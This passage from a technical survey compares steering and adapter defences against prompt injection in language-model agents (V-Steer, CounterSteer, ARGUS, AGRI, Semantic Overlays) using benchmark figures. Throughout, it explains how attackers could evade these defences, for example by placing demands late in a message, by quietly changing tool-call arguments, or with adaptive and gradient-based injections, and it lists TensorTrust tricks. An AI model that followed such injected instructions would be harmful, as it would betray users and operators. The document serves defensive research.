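Averaged over all of IHEval, V-Steer with the reminder roughly matched HieraCRO, another form of hierarchy training, on three of the four models. It scored 65.6% against 65.2% on Qwen2.5-32B, 54.2% against 52.5% on the 14B model and 47.6% against 46.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. This is a strong result for a method that needs no training. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, HieraCRO scored 41.8%, ahead of V-Steer both with the reminder (33.0%) and without it (37.0%).

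V-Steer's safety scores relied on unusual help. The benchmark's records marked exactly which words in the user's message were the attack, and V-Steer weakened those words. Anyone with that information could delete the words instead. Even with this help, the Llama model protected the access code in only 19.4% of extraction attempts, up from 11.3%. It did better at withholding "Access Granted", with its score rising from 19.2% to 58.7%.

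Zeng, Lee and colleagues suggest that extraction is harder to prevent because the model has to withhold information instead of following a specific requirement. The edit may also make the model more likely to reveal the discount code, because it strengthens the entire system message, including the code. If so, the shop could strengthen only the rule against revealing the code, but the experiments don't test this.

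IHEval also tests injections in tool outputs, where V-Steer scored 0.0%. This is weak evidence about the boundary between trusted instructions and data. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 0.0% on the version of that task where the instructions agreed, compared with 91.0% when everything was in a single user message. The model evidently couldn't handle the tool format, with or without an attack. The evidence for V-Steer therefore concerns the boundary between the system prompt and the user.

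### The cost when nothing conflicts

Most customers break no rules, so a good defence should change little when the instructions agree. V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 55.6% to 53.6% on the versions of IHEval's tasks without conflicting instructions. Scores fell most on the two safety tasks, by 8.6 and 7.5 percentage points. Users only enter passwords in these versions of the safety tasks, so the edit made the model worse at guarding access even without an attack.

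Tests of general ability contain no conflicting phrase to find, so Zeng, Lee and colleagues used the variant that edits whole messages. In the selected heads, this variant cuts the stored values of the user's message, which contains the exam question, to a quarter of their original size. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. Scores on two other tests, one of instruction-following and one of reasoning, fell by about 2 points each.

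An operator can reduce this drop in MMLU score by weakening the user's message less. When the factor was 0.75 instead of 0.25, the MMLU score was 64.2% and compliance on Control Illusion was 60.6%. Strengthening the system prompt alone gave the same MMLU score but only 42.5% compliance.

Hierarchy training can in principle avoid this trade-off, because a trained model can respond differently when instructions conflict, as Chen and colleagues argue for HIPO. V-Steer chooses heads for each prompt but always applies the same factors to them.

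### The edit favours the span it is given

In another part of Control Illusion, both requirements are in the user's message, with one attributed to a CEO and the other to an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's requirement 42.1% of the time. To counteract the model's bias towards people with social status, Zeng, Lee and colleagues used V-Steer to strengthen the intern's words and weaken the CEO's. The rate fell to 14.9%, and the method worked on all three models.

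The experiment also shows that V-Steer cannot determine which instructions should take priority. The same is true of the role-agnostic steering vector that Zeng found earlier, but with V-Steer the harness's labels at least set which instructions to favor, so those labels are critical. If the shop's software copied product reviews into the system prompt, the variant that edits whole messages would multiply the stored values for a sentence planted by a stranger by 3.5.

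### Attackers who know about the edit

None of the four methods was tested against an attacker who optimised text to defeat it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which presents a different internal defence, similarly notes that the papers on V-Steer and several related methods report no agentic tests against an attacker who knew of the defence. V-Steer's safety tests use fixed attack texts from a benchmark that came out before V-Steer.

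A high score on fixed attacks can also be misleading. When Zeng, Lee and colleagues used stronger factors, the model resisted more attempts to make it say "Access Granted", but partly because its output was becoming incoherent. They warn against choosing factors by average score alone.

An attacker might exploit the fact that V-Steer selects its heads from the first token of the answer and keeps the edit in place until the answer ends. For example, a customer could ask the assistant to explain how the kettle works and to give the discount code in the last sentence. The first token would then belong to a harmless explanation, and the heads that matter for it may not be the ones that later carry the demand for the code. An attacker could also spread the demand over a long message, as the theory behind InstABoost suggests, or use an attack like ASTRA to draw more attention to it. V-Steer changes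 the balance between the two spans by a factor of 14 in a selected head, so the attacker would need to offset that factor or work through heads that V-Steer didn't edit.

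## Subtracting an "obey this" direction from tool results: CounterSteer

CounterSteer, a defence that Mark Russinovich of Microsoft introduced in September 2026, weakens the product page's influence on the model, whereas V-Steer strengthens the operator's rule against the customer. While the model reads a tool result, software subtracts a fixed vector from the residual stream at every token of that result. This is meant to remove whatever makes the text act as an instruction while leaving the facts about the kettle readable.

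The model's weights stay the same, and the harness only has to indicate where each tool result starts and ends. The software never edits the customer's messages, even when a customer pastes in text from a poisoned page.

Many earlier steering vectors predicted whether a model would obey an instruction but did not control whether it obeyed. Much of the work on CounterSteer therefore went into a procedure for finding a vector that does control obedience. This procedure has to be run separately for each model.

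### Five steps to a direction

Russinovich first built paired episodes from retrieved records that contain an injected instruction, varying its wording from a bare request to an explicit claim to override earlier instructions. Some episodes also tell the model, in trusted text, to do what the document says. For GPT-OSS-20B, 24 records with 24 variants each made 576 episodes. The software averages the residual stream over the injected text in each episode, then removes what all variants of the same record have in common, so that the record's topic isn't mistaken for a sign of obedience.

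The second step compares the episodes in which the model followed the injection with those in which it resisted:

$$d=\mu_{\mathrm{followed}}-\mu_{\mathrm{resisted}}$$

Scaling $d$ to length 1 gives the direction $\hat d$. In the earlier invented example, $d$ lies almost entirely along B, the coordinate that decides the outcome, whereas the probe's direction lay almost entirely along A. But a difference in means can also pick out a coordinate that accompanies obedience without causing it, so the later steps are still needed.

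The third step screens the candidates, but only to rank them. A good direction should be similar when fitted on different parts of the data. It should also separate injections the model followed from those it resisted, at a level of claimed authority not used in the fit. GLM-4.5-Air's direction scored only 0.31 to 0.33 for agreement between parts of the data, far below the reference value of 0.70, but Russinovich kept it and it passed the remaining tests.

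The fourth step is a causal test, which requires the model to follow injections less often when the vector is subtracted and more often when it is added. Adding the vector matters because almost any damaging edit will make a model fail at the attacker's task, but damage is unlikely to make it more obedient. Adding it raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air. On Gemma-4-31B, the attacks in this test already succeeded every time, so only subtraction could show an effect.

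The test ruled out a "prohibition" direction that separated unseen attacks cleanly, because steering with it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Russinovich also rejected settings at which the model stopped acting.

Finally, the software refits the surviving direction on all the records and applies it at three layers, with a strength chosen on development data.

Russinovich also tested role confusion directly, which Ye and colleagues did not do, by changing the role representation without changing the text. On GPT-OSS-20B, steering along a direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B it had no effect at a comparable strength, although the "obey this" direction did. Role confusion therefore seems to be part of the cause of successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, but at most a symptom on Qwen3-30B. The GPT-OSS-20B version of CounterSteer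 combines the "obey this" and role directions in an 8:1 ratio.

### What the edit does to a token

At each chosen layer, the software replaces the vector $h$ of a tool-result token with

$$h'=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h-\alpha\sigma\hat d\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the fitting data along $\hat d$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The fraction has length 1, so multiplying it by the length of $h$ gives the new vector the same length as the old one.

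Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with $\hat d$ along the first axis and $\alpha\sigma=3$. A token at (3, 4) has length 5. Subtracting 3 along the first axis removes the token's component along the "obey this" direction, leaving (0, 4). Rescaling to the original length then gives (0, 5).

The software subtracts the same amount from tokens that had no "obey this" component. A harmless word at (0, 5) moves to (−3, 5), which rescales to about (−2.6, 4.3). This helps explain why the edit lowers utility somewhat even on clean pages. In an early run on AgentDojo, two random vectors of the same size lowered utility by 22 and 27 percentage points, while the fitted one lowered it by 15, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the tokens at all.

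Rescaling gives attackers a possible way to weaken the defense, because a longer vector turns less. For example, a token at (6, 8) moves to (3, 8) before rescaling, so it keeps part of its first component. Russinovich calculated that if an attacker could make the vectors of the injected words 25% longer, which is equivalent to cutting the strength by a fifth, attacks in one test would succeed 59.6% of the time instead of 9.6%. None of the 14 kinds of text he tried lengthened the vectors by more than 0.6%, so this attack failed. The calculation still shows that there is little room for error in setting the strength.

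The edit applies only while the model processes the prompt. It doesn't change the vectors of tokens the model generates, but those tokens still attend to the edited keys and values in the cache. Processing a prompt took 0.181 seconds with the edit and 0.182 seconds without it.

### Five models on AgentDojo

Russinovich tested each model on the same 180 AgentDojo cases, using the benchmark's static attacks. The last column gives the tasks completed without an attack, as a share of those the undefended model completed.

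| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, CounterSteer | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Two of the utility figures make the defence look better than it is. AgentDojo's checker requires exact text matches, and GPT-OSS-20B often writes unusual spaces and hyphens. Its 94.4% falls to 85.2% if these are not treated as ordinary characters. Llama-3.1-8B completes only about a quarter of the tasks without the defence, so it had little utility to lose. GLM-4.5-Air lost no utility on AgentDojo but kept only 78.8% on AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended.

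A separate test measured how well GPT-OSS-20B could reason about edited text. When exam questions were in a tool result, the edit left the model's score on school mathematics unchanged but lowered its score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from 81.0% to 70.2%. Its score didn't drop when the right answer was listed first, but fell by 9 to 12 points when the right answer was in any other position. The model sometimes compared the later options badly or kept quoting the question until it ran out of tokens. The shop's assistant might have the same problem if a customer asks it to choose between four kettles on a page.

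### Attackers who adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo that works without the target model's weights or any information about the defence. It starts from existing injections and ranks them by the number of user tasks in which each one succeeds. A strong language model is then given the ranking to diagnose why some attempts failed and write a new injection. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best injection. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that filters injections out of tool results, from 0% to 28.0%.

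Against GPT-OSS-20B, AutoDojo succeeded 67.3% of the time with no defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. CounterSteer cut the success rate by about three quarters on both models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it only cut the rate from 37.7% to 30.7%. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air have not been tested with an adaptive attack, so the low success rates of static attacks on them are weaker evidence that CounterSteer works.

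On GPT-OSS-20B, the starting injections succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. This could mean that the defence is hard to optimise against, but six rounds is also very few compared with the 800 attempts per case in SecPO's tests.

Russinovich then tested a white-box attack with full access to the defended GPT-OSS-20B, including the exact vector and its strength. The attack used GCG, a gradient-based search, to find a suffix to add to each injection. It succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret. The attack was weak, though. On the undefended model, the injections worked in 22 cases with these suffixes and 26 without them. The attention gates of Shilov and colleagues also looked strong until the researchers adapted a white-box attack to them. CounterSteer has not been tested against a comparable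 attack, and Russinovich lists another gap, text optimised to have little of the "obey this" direction in the first place.

He also replayed the 2,018 LLMail-Inject attacks that had beaten the contest's defences. They succeeded in 128 of 2,052 episodes on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and in none with CounterSteer. Few worked even without a defence because people had written them for other models.

### When the attacker only changes an argument

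Suppose the customer asks the shop's assistant to email her the kettle's manual. A planted sentence could tell the assistant to send the discount code somewhere, which would take a tool call that nobody asked for. Russinovich calls this tool hijacking. The planted sentence could instead say, in a neutral tone, that manuals now go to a different address. The assistant would then make the call the customer wanted, but with one argument changed, which Russinovich calls parameter manipulation.

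CounterSteer does much better against tool hijacking than against parameter manipulation. Russinovich took 18 development samples for each attack on GPT-OSS-20B, tried 24 wordings on every sample, and counted a sample as broken if any wording worked. Tool hijacking broke 3 of the 18 samples and parameter manipulation broke 13. The table compares defences on parameter manipulation.

| Defence | Samples broken | Success rate per attempt |
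|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

SecAlign, the only defence in the table that trains the model, nearly closed the gap. Its training data for this test included the same levels of claimed authority and the same voices as the attacks, so the result doesn't show that it would resist unfamiliar wordings. But CounterSteer failed even though its fitting data covered much the same range.

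Bland corrections of a value were among the most successful wordings. Russinovich had fitted the direction to injections that mostly claim some authority, and it suppresses those best. In his tests, the edit cut the success of authority-styled attacks by 65% to 79%, but cut the success of a bare instruction by only 34%.

He attributes the failure to where the model's decision to adopt the attacker's value forms. Linear probes on the injected text could not predict that decision, scoring 0.527 where guessing scores 0.5, and probes on the rest of the prompt did no better. Probes at the point where the model writes the argument scored between 0.82 and 0.90. The transcripts are consistent with this explanation. The model first quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning, then adopts it, and writes the changed value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the model has repeated the instruction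 in its own text, which CounterSteer does not edit.

To fix this, Russinovich also tried steering while the model writes, at the largest strength that left it able to act. The number of successful attacks in a fixed set of 65 went from 5 to 4, and the search over wordings still broke 11 of 18 samples. The signal was again readable but gave little control over the model, perhaps because it only reflects a choice the model has already made.

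This account is plausible but incomplete. A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. Editing the model's representations of the retrieved text also prevented most fixed attacks of this kind. On held-out web pages, their success rate fell from 96.2% to 13.5% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air. How the model processes the planted sentence must therefore affect whether it later adopts the value.

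### When the user tells the model to obey

On GPT-OSS-20B, all 14 static AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against CounterSteer were in tasks where the user asks the assistant to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. Nine user tasks of this kind account for 36 of the 180 cases. In the other 141 cases with a valid result, attacks succeeded 55 times without CounterSteer and never with it.

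Russinovich thought of this division after seeing which attacks had survived, so it calls for some caution. But he sorted the cases by the user's request alone and applied the same rule to the undefended model. The division fits other models less well. On GLM-4.5-Air, 7 of the 10 surviving attacks came from a single task of this kind, while on Qwen3-30B, 5 of the 13 came from tasks with no delegation.

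In these tasks the model should treat the file as a source of instructions. The episodes used for fitting include such tasks, and Russinovich found that the "obey this" signal is weaker or absent in them, so there is less to subtract. He considers delegated authority outside CounterSteer's scope and leaves it to software that tracks where each value came from.

Ma and colleagues found a related pattern across many defences. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests give every detail, such as a new postal address. Others name the action but leave a detail open, such as paying the bill in a certain file. A few leave even the action open, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, static attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on this last kind of task, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds.

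The more a user delegates to the model, the less an injection has to look like an instruction. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack that worked best against GPT-OSS-20B was an extra line on a bill. AutoDojo succeeded against CounterSteer 45.8% of the time on these tasks, compared with its average of 17.5%.

### Editing only when a detector fires

CounterSteer edits every tool result, clean or not. Two other defences first use a probe to decide whether there is anything to defend against.

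Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed *ARGUS* for models that take images, video and sound. They argue that most inputs are harmless and that editing all of them would make the model worse for no benefit. A probe in the early layers therefore checks for an injection. If it finds one, the software steers the middle layers away from the attacker's instruction and towards the user's as the model writes its answer.

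The strength varies from token to token. Let $a$ be the model's state at one layer, and let $w\cdot a+b$ be a probe's score, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. After the first token, which gets a fixed push, the software subtracts $\alpha w$ with

$$\alpha=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{w\cdot a+b+\tau}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)$$

This brings the score down to $-\tau$, a typical value for a model that is following the user. If $w$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 1, a score of 2 gives $\alpha=3$ and a new score of −1. A score of −1.5 is already below −1, so $\alpha$ is zero and the state doesn't change. CounterSteer would subtract the same amount in both cases.

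Another probe checks the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to have followed the attacker. On images, ARGUS lowered the share of injected instructions that Qwen2-VL-7B carried out from 25.1% to 4.3% without this final check, and to 0.1% with it. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 49.6%. Results for video and sound were similar. However, the attacks were simple. Each told the model to ignore other instructions and print random strings, and none adapted to the defence.

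The second defence, AGRI, uses a probe in the same way but does not edit the model's states. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to tell whether the latest tool result contains an injection. In eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts not seen in training. The signal is present even when the attack succeeds, as the probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.999 on injections that a search had found to work on that model.

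Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. They found that models under attack often didn't mention the risk in their reasoning, or mentioned it and went ahead anyway. AGRI tries to close the gap by writing a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fires, and for the next three turns. On a hard set of AgentDojo cases, this lowered the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 44.0% to 7.0%. The share of clean tasks completed fell from 70.6% to 66.8%, compared with 56.0% when the warning was always on, so using the probe to decide when to warn preserved more of the model's performance.

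Russinovich argues for leaving out the detector because an attacker can't evade a decision the defence never makes. When he ran AutoDojo against AGRI, though, the model often carried out the attack even after the probe fired and the warning was inserted, so evasion was not the main problem.

### The defences in one harness

CachePrune, like CounterSteer, acts on every tool result without a detector. It edits the KV cache, removing the parts of the stored vectors that contribute most to the model treating the text as a task. It finds those parts using a small set of examples and an attribution method that traces the model's response back to the cache.

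Russinovich compared these defences under AutoDojo, using the same cases for each. Utility is again the share of the undefended model's clean tasks. CounterSteer's figure for GPT-OSS-20B is lower than the 94.4% above and comes from a second run, made alongside the other defences.

| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B, ASR | GPT-OSS-20B, utility | Qwen3-30B, ASR | Qwen3-30B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 100% | 73.0% | 100% |
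| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 90.6% | 18.8% | 94.1% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 78.0% | 41.1% | 100% |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 88.7% | 55.8% | not measured |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 58.2% | 36.0% | 62.7% |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | 90.4% | not measured | not measured |

PIGuard had a low rate on GPT-OSS-20B, but it also deleted more than half of the harmless tool messages. AGRI stopped slightly more attacks than CounterSteer on GPT-OSS-20B but far fewer on Qwen3-30B. A warning can help only to the extent that the model's reasoning governs its actions, which varies between models.

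The comparison is weakened by the fact that Russinovich built several of the rival defences himself. He found no public code for CachePrune, so he wrote his own version and first checked it in a setting like the original one, where it lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 51% to 1%. It may still be at a disadvantage on GPT-OSS-20B. CachePrune uses the difference between obeying and resisting at the first token of the response, but a reasoning model begins the same way in both cases, and the difference appeared only 4 to 36 tokens later. This agrees with his account of where the model's behaviour is determined, but it also means that CachePrune was tested outside the conditions it was designed for.

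The version matters more for AGRI. Russinovich trained new probes and wrote the rest of the method's code from the published description. His version kept 78.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's utility, whereas the figures from Dong and colleagues imply about 95%. The two tests used different settings, and in his test the warning made the model reread so much that its context grew about tenfold. If AGRI could keep 95% in his harness with the same attack success rate, it would beat CounterSteer on that model in both utility and attack success rate. He left ARGUS out because his attempt to adapt its strength rule to text gave no valid measurement.

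SecAlign is the only trained defence in the table, and Russinovich trained this version too. On GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign matched CounterSteer against AutoDojo with the same loss of utility, and was far better against changed arguments. CounterSteer's advantage is that it does not change the model's weights, so an operator can switch it off or adjust its strength without retraining. Russinovich did not compare CounterSteer with SecOPD or SecPO, or test it against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to defeat it.

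## Trained marks on untrusted spans: Semantic Overlays

CounterSteer subtracts one fixed vector from every token of a tool result. *Semantic Overlays*, which Joshua Penman introduced in late 2026, edits the same tokens, but its edit is learned and can vary from token to token. The harness marks a span, such as the shop's product page, and small networks called adapters change the residual stream only at that span's tokens. Penman trained one such overlay to mean "do not execute instructions in this span".

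The model's weights stay frozen, so a prompt without marks runs exactly as before. Like CounterSteer, the adapters work only while the model reads the prompt. A stranger's review can't add or remove a mark, but its text can influence the edit because the adapters compute the edit from the residual stream. An attacker could therefore optimise the text to counter the edit.

### An edit that depends on the token

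An adapter reads the vector $h$ of a marked token at the input of one layer and adds a correction to it:

$$h\leftarrow h+W_{\mathrm{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\,n(h))\odot W_{\mathrm{in}}\,n(h)\big)$$

Here $n(h)$ is $h$ rescaled to a standard size. The matrices $W_g$ and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ each reduce the 4,096 numbers in $n(h)$ to 128. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The operator $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

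Penman worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, and put an adapter at every layer except the first. That makes

$$31\times3\times4{,}096\times128=48{,}758{,}784$$

trained numbers, or about 0.5% of the size of the model.

In the two-dimensional example for CounterSteer, subtracting 3 along the "obey this" axis corrected a token at (3, 4) but also moved a harmless token at (0, 5). A hypothetical adapter could read only the first coordinate $x$, skip the rescaling and subtract $0.35\,x\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ from it. This subtracts 3 when $x=3$, moving the first token to (0, 4), and nothing when $x=0$, so the harmless token stays where it was.

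Penman saw the benefit of this in a different experiment, in which overlays made the model treat code as if it were in another language, such as Python. When asked to copy a marked snippet, the model was supposed to rewrite it in that language. In an early version, a constant vector at each layer made the model use the right language 97% of the time, but its code attempted the snippet's task only 5% of the time. With adapters, it attempted the task 58% of the time. The constant edit was about as large as the residual stream vector and erased much of the information about what the snippet was about. The adapters mostly subtracted the direction of the snippet's real language, which a constant vector can't do because that language varies between snippets.

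The first layer has no adapter because an earlier overlay with one there made the model read marked text less accurately. With that overlay, the model resisted attacks just as well but quoted marked passages exactly only 86.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the original model. Penman traced most of the damage to the adapter that edited the token embeddings. Without it, and with more copying of random strings in training, the model quoted all 500 test passages exactly. This may be relevant to ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings and whose GPT-OSS-20B version misread emails.

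### Training on the model's own clean answers

A program builds each training example by planting an instruction in a passage, giving the model a task such as summarising the passage, and marking the whole passage. The target is the answer the frozen model writes when the passage doesn't contain the planted instruction. For the shop, this would be the assistant's answer about induction hobs if nobody had tampered with the reviews. Training uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but adjusts only the adapters. The input is sometimes the poisoned passage and sometimes the clean one, so that the overlay also learns to leave answers alone when there is no attack. SecOPD and SecPO also get their training signal from the clean input, but they use it to change the model's weights.

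Many of the planted instructions are trivia questions. Penman kept only the 231 of 494 questions that the frozen model answered correctly when asked directly. Otherwise, a model that obeyed the planted question but got the answer wrong would seem to have resisted. This screening raised the undefended model's measured rate of obeying planted instructions from 40% to 68%.

About 30% of the training examples do other things, such as asking the model to quote the marked text, count its web addresses or check an access code. Raising the share of quoting tasks from 4.3% to 10% lowered the SEP score by 3.7 points and roughly doubled the success rate of attacks on access rules.

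### Results on static attacks

Most of the tests concern the boundary between trusted instructions and data. AlpacaFarm has 208 tasks, each with a planted command to print "hacked", and a task counts as broken if any of four static attacks works.

The table also includes a newer benchmark, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which plants more realistic instructions in passages that a model uses to answer questions. The instructions tell the model to add a phishing link, promote a product, claim that the user's access has expired, or pretend that the system has failed. Undefended commercial models from 2025 did badly on one of its datasets, SQuAD v2, where GPT-5 carried out 70% of the instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 31%.

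| Test on Qwen3.5-9B | No defence | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| SEP score | 24.3% | 98.8% |
| SEP utility | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| AlpacaFarm (ASR) | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| PIArena, SQuAD v2 (ASR) | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| PIArena, two other datasets (ASR) | 53.0% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo (ASR) | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The SEP result overstates the overlay's advantage over other defences, because SEP closely resembles the training data. Both place a harmless question in a passage from an unrelated task. The attacks in the other benchmarks never share more than seven consecutive words with the training text, although they use familiar tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is finished. Of PIArena's 200 SQuAD passages, 71 also appear in the training data, but the attacks failed on the other passages too.

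SEP also has a grading error. It counts a probe as executed if the witness appears anywhere in the output, even inside another word, so "pen" matches "open". Requiring an exact whole word would miss "bananas" when the witness is "banana", so Penman accepts whole words with common endings. This correction barely changes the undefended model's score, which was 24.0% under the old rule. It matters more with a strong defence, because few real matches remain and false ones make up a larger share. With the overlay, the correction lowers the share of probes executed in the data from 2.9% to 1.2% and raises the score from 97.2% to 98.8%.

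Chen and colleagues found the same fault when they tested SecPO. They checked 1,024 outputs by hand and saw that the original rule had wrongly counted 67 attacks as successful. Small differences between strong defences on SEP therefore mean little unless the same rule produced both scores.

Marking long documents made the model less accurate, a problem that did not appear in the short benchmarks. Penman hid the answer to a question among many passages and marked all of them. In prompts of 2,000 tokens, the model answered about as well as without marks. Marking lowered the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 77.0% at 16,000 tokens, and from 80.0% to 71.5% at 32,000. The model sometimes answered from the wrong passage or repeated part of the question. The training examples were much shorter than these prompts, so training on longer ones might fix this.

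### TensorTrust and rules about access

Most of the planted text in these benchmarks has nothing to do with the operator's rules. TensorTrust is closer to the shop's problem, because its attackers try to break a rule that protects a secret. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which each player writes instructions telling a language model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code. Other players can't see the instructions or the code. The software inserts their text between the defender's opening and closing instructions, and they try to make the model grant access or reveal the code.

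Players wrote more than 126,000 attacks. Some claimed that the earlier instructions were a mistake, some asked the model to play a talking door with a new code, and others began with long rows of repeated characters. Toyer and colleagues built their benchmark from attacks that worked on at least two of three models from 2023. The attacks are therefore dated, though many still work on newer open models. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), 78% of attacks on other players in the game targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Penman compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including DefensiveTokens, which puts a few trained tokens in front of the prompt.

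| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Successful hijacks | SEP utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 91.3% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 91.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 43.2% | 78.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 36.5% | 55.3% |
| Overlay | 4.4% | 89.3% |

The overlay also cut successful extractions of the code from 74.2% to 7.7%. The model still accepted the right code 95.9% of the time, so the drop didn't come from refusing everyone.

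Training data probably explains part of the gap between 4.4% and 43.2%. In 10.5% of the training examples for the Qwen overlay, the model has to check the marked text for a valid access code and decide whether to let the sender in. Some of these examples add an unauthorised request after a correct code, and others contain an injection and no code. This is very close to the task in TensorTrust, whereas Meta-SecAlign's training data consists mostly of ordinary instructions. Penman says the attacks resemble nothing in the overlay's training data, which is true of their wording but not of the task. The Llama overlay used an earlier mix of data, so its share of access-code examples may have been different.

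TensorTrust puts the attacker in the user's position, so it tests the system prompt against the user. Marking the attacker's text as non-executable suits the game because an honest player only enters a code for the model to compare. The shop couldn't mark its customers' messages this way because the assistant has to do what customers ask.

Scoring TensorTrust properly required several corrections. The test software used for ASIDE had no place for instructions after the attacker's text, so it discarded 78% of the benchmark. In about a third of the remaining items, the prompt never stated the code, so the model could only guess whether to accept it. Penman kept all 776 items and left the defender's closing instructions unmarked. To measure whether the right code still worked, he used only the items where the undefended model accepted it. This also removes items that contradict themselves, such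 as one that defines the code as Einstein's mass–energy equation followed by an Inca leader's name but records it without the name. The overlay's gain doesn't depend on these corrections. On ASIDE's smaller set, the overlay lowered the hijack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 50.9% to 8.5%.

### The same data with and without changes to the weights

To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Penman trained six other defences on the overlay's training examples. Four are LoRAs, which add small trained changes to the model's weights. The first encloses the untrusted span in reserved tokens, the second uses ordinary delimiters, and the third uses no marker. The fourth also uses reserved tokens but is trained with SecAlign's loss (DPO).

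The other two leave the weights frozen and edit only the marked span. One adds a constant trained vector at each layer, much like AIR but without training the rest of the model. The other, LoReFT, is a low-rank edit:

$$h\leftarrow h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out eight directions in the residual stream, and the edit replaces the values of $h$ along them with $Wh+b$. LoReFT has 2.1 million trained parameters, about 4% as many as the overlay.

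| Method on Qwen3.5-9B | SEP score | SEP utility | TensorTrust hijacks | AlpacaFarm ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| LoRA, reserved tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, ordinary delimiters | 97.4% | 80.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| LoRA with SecAlign's loss | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Constant vectors on the span | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
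| LoReFT on the span | 99.0% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

Every method trained the model to ignore stray questions in the data, but only the edits on the span kept SEP utility. In one example, the trusted instructions were to modernise the opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* and name the river that runs through London. The model with an earlier version of the reserved-token LoRA rewrote the line but did not name the river, while the model with the overlay did both.

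The likely reason is that a LoRA changes the computation at every position. It can lower its training loss by ignoring extra questions wherever they appear, including in the trusted instructions. An edit on the span can't do this as easily, because tokens before the span can't attend to it and the model processes them exactly as before.

This is the most direct evidence so far that editing a span can preserve behaviour that changing the weights damages, when both methods use the same training data. The edit also needs very little capacity. Even constant vectors came close to the full overlay on most tests, so the main benefit comes from placing a trained edit on the right tokens. Making the adapters depend on the residual stream helped mainly on TensorTrust. In repeated runs with random sampling, hijacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the overlay and 9.9% against LoReFT.

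The damage to the LoRAs was narrower than the SEP utility figures suggest. On two PIArena datasets, they answered 72% to 74% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 74% for the overlay. Their SEP utility also varied greatly during training. The table shows the best checkpoint for the LoRA with reserved tokens, but most of its checkpoints scored 20% to 26%. A better training method might avoid the problem altogether. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO, its SEP utility rose from 93.0% to 94.3%. However, they measured utility by the quality of answers, which might not reveal whether a model skips extra questions from a trusted source.

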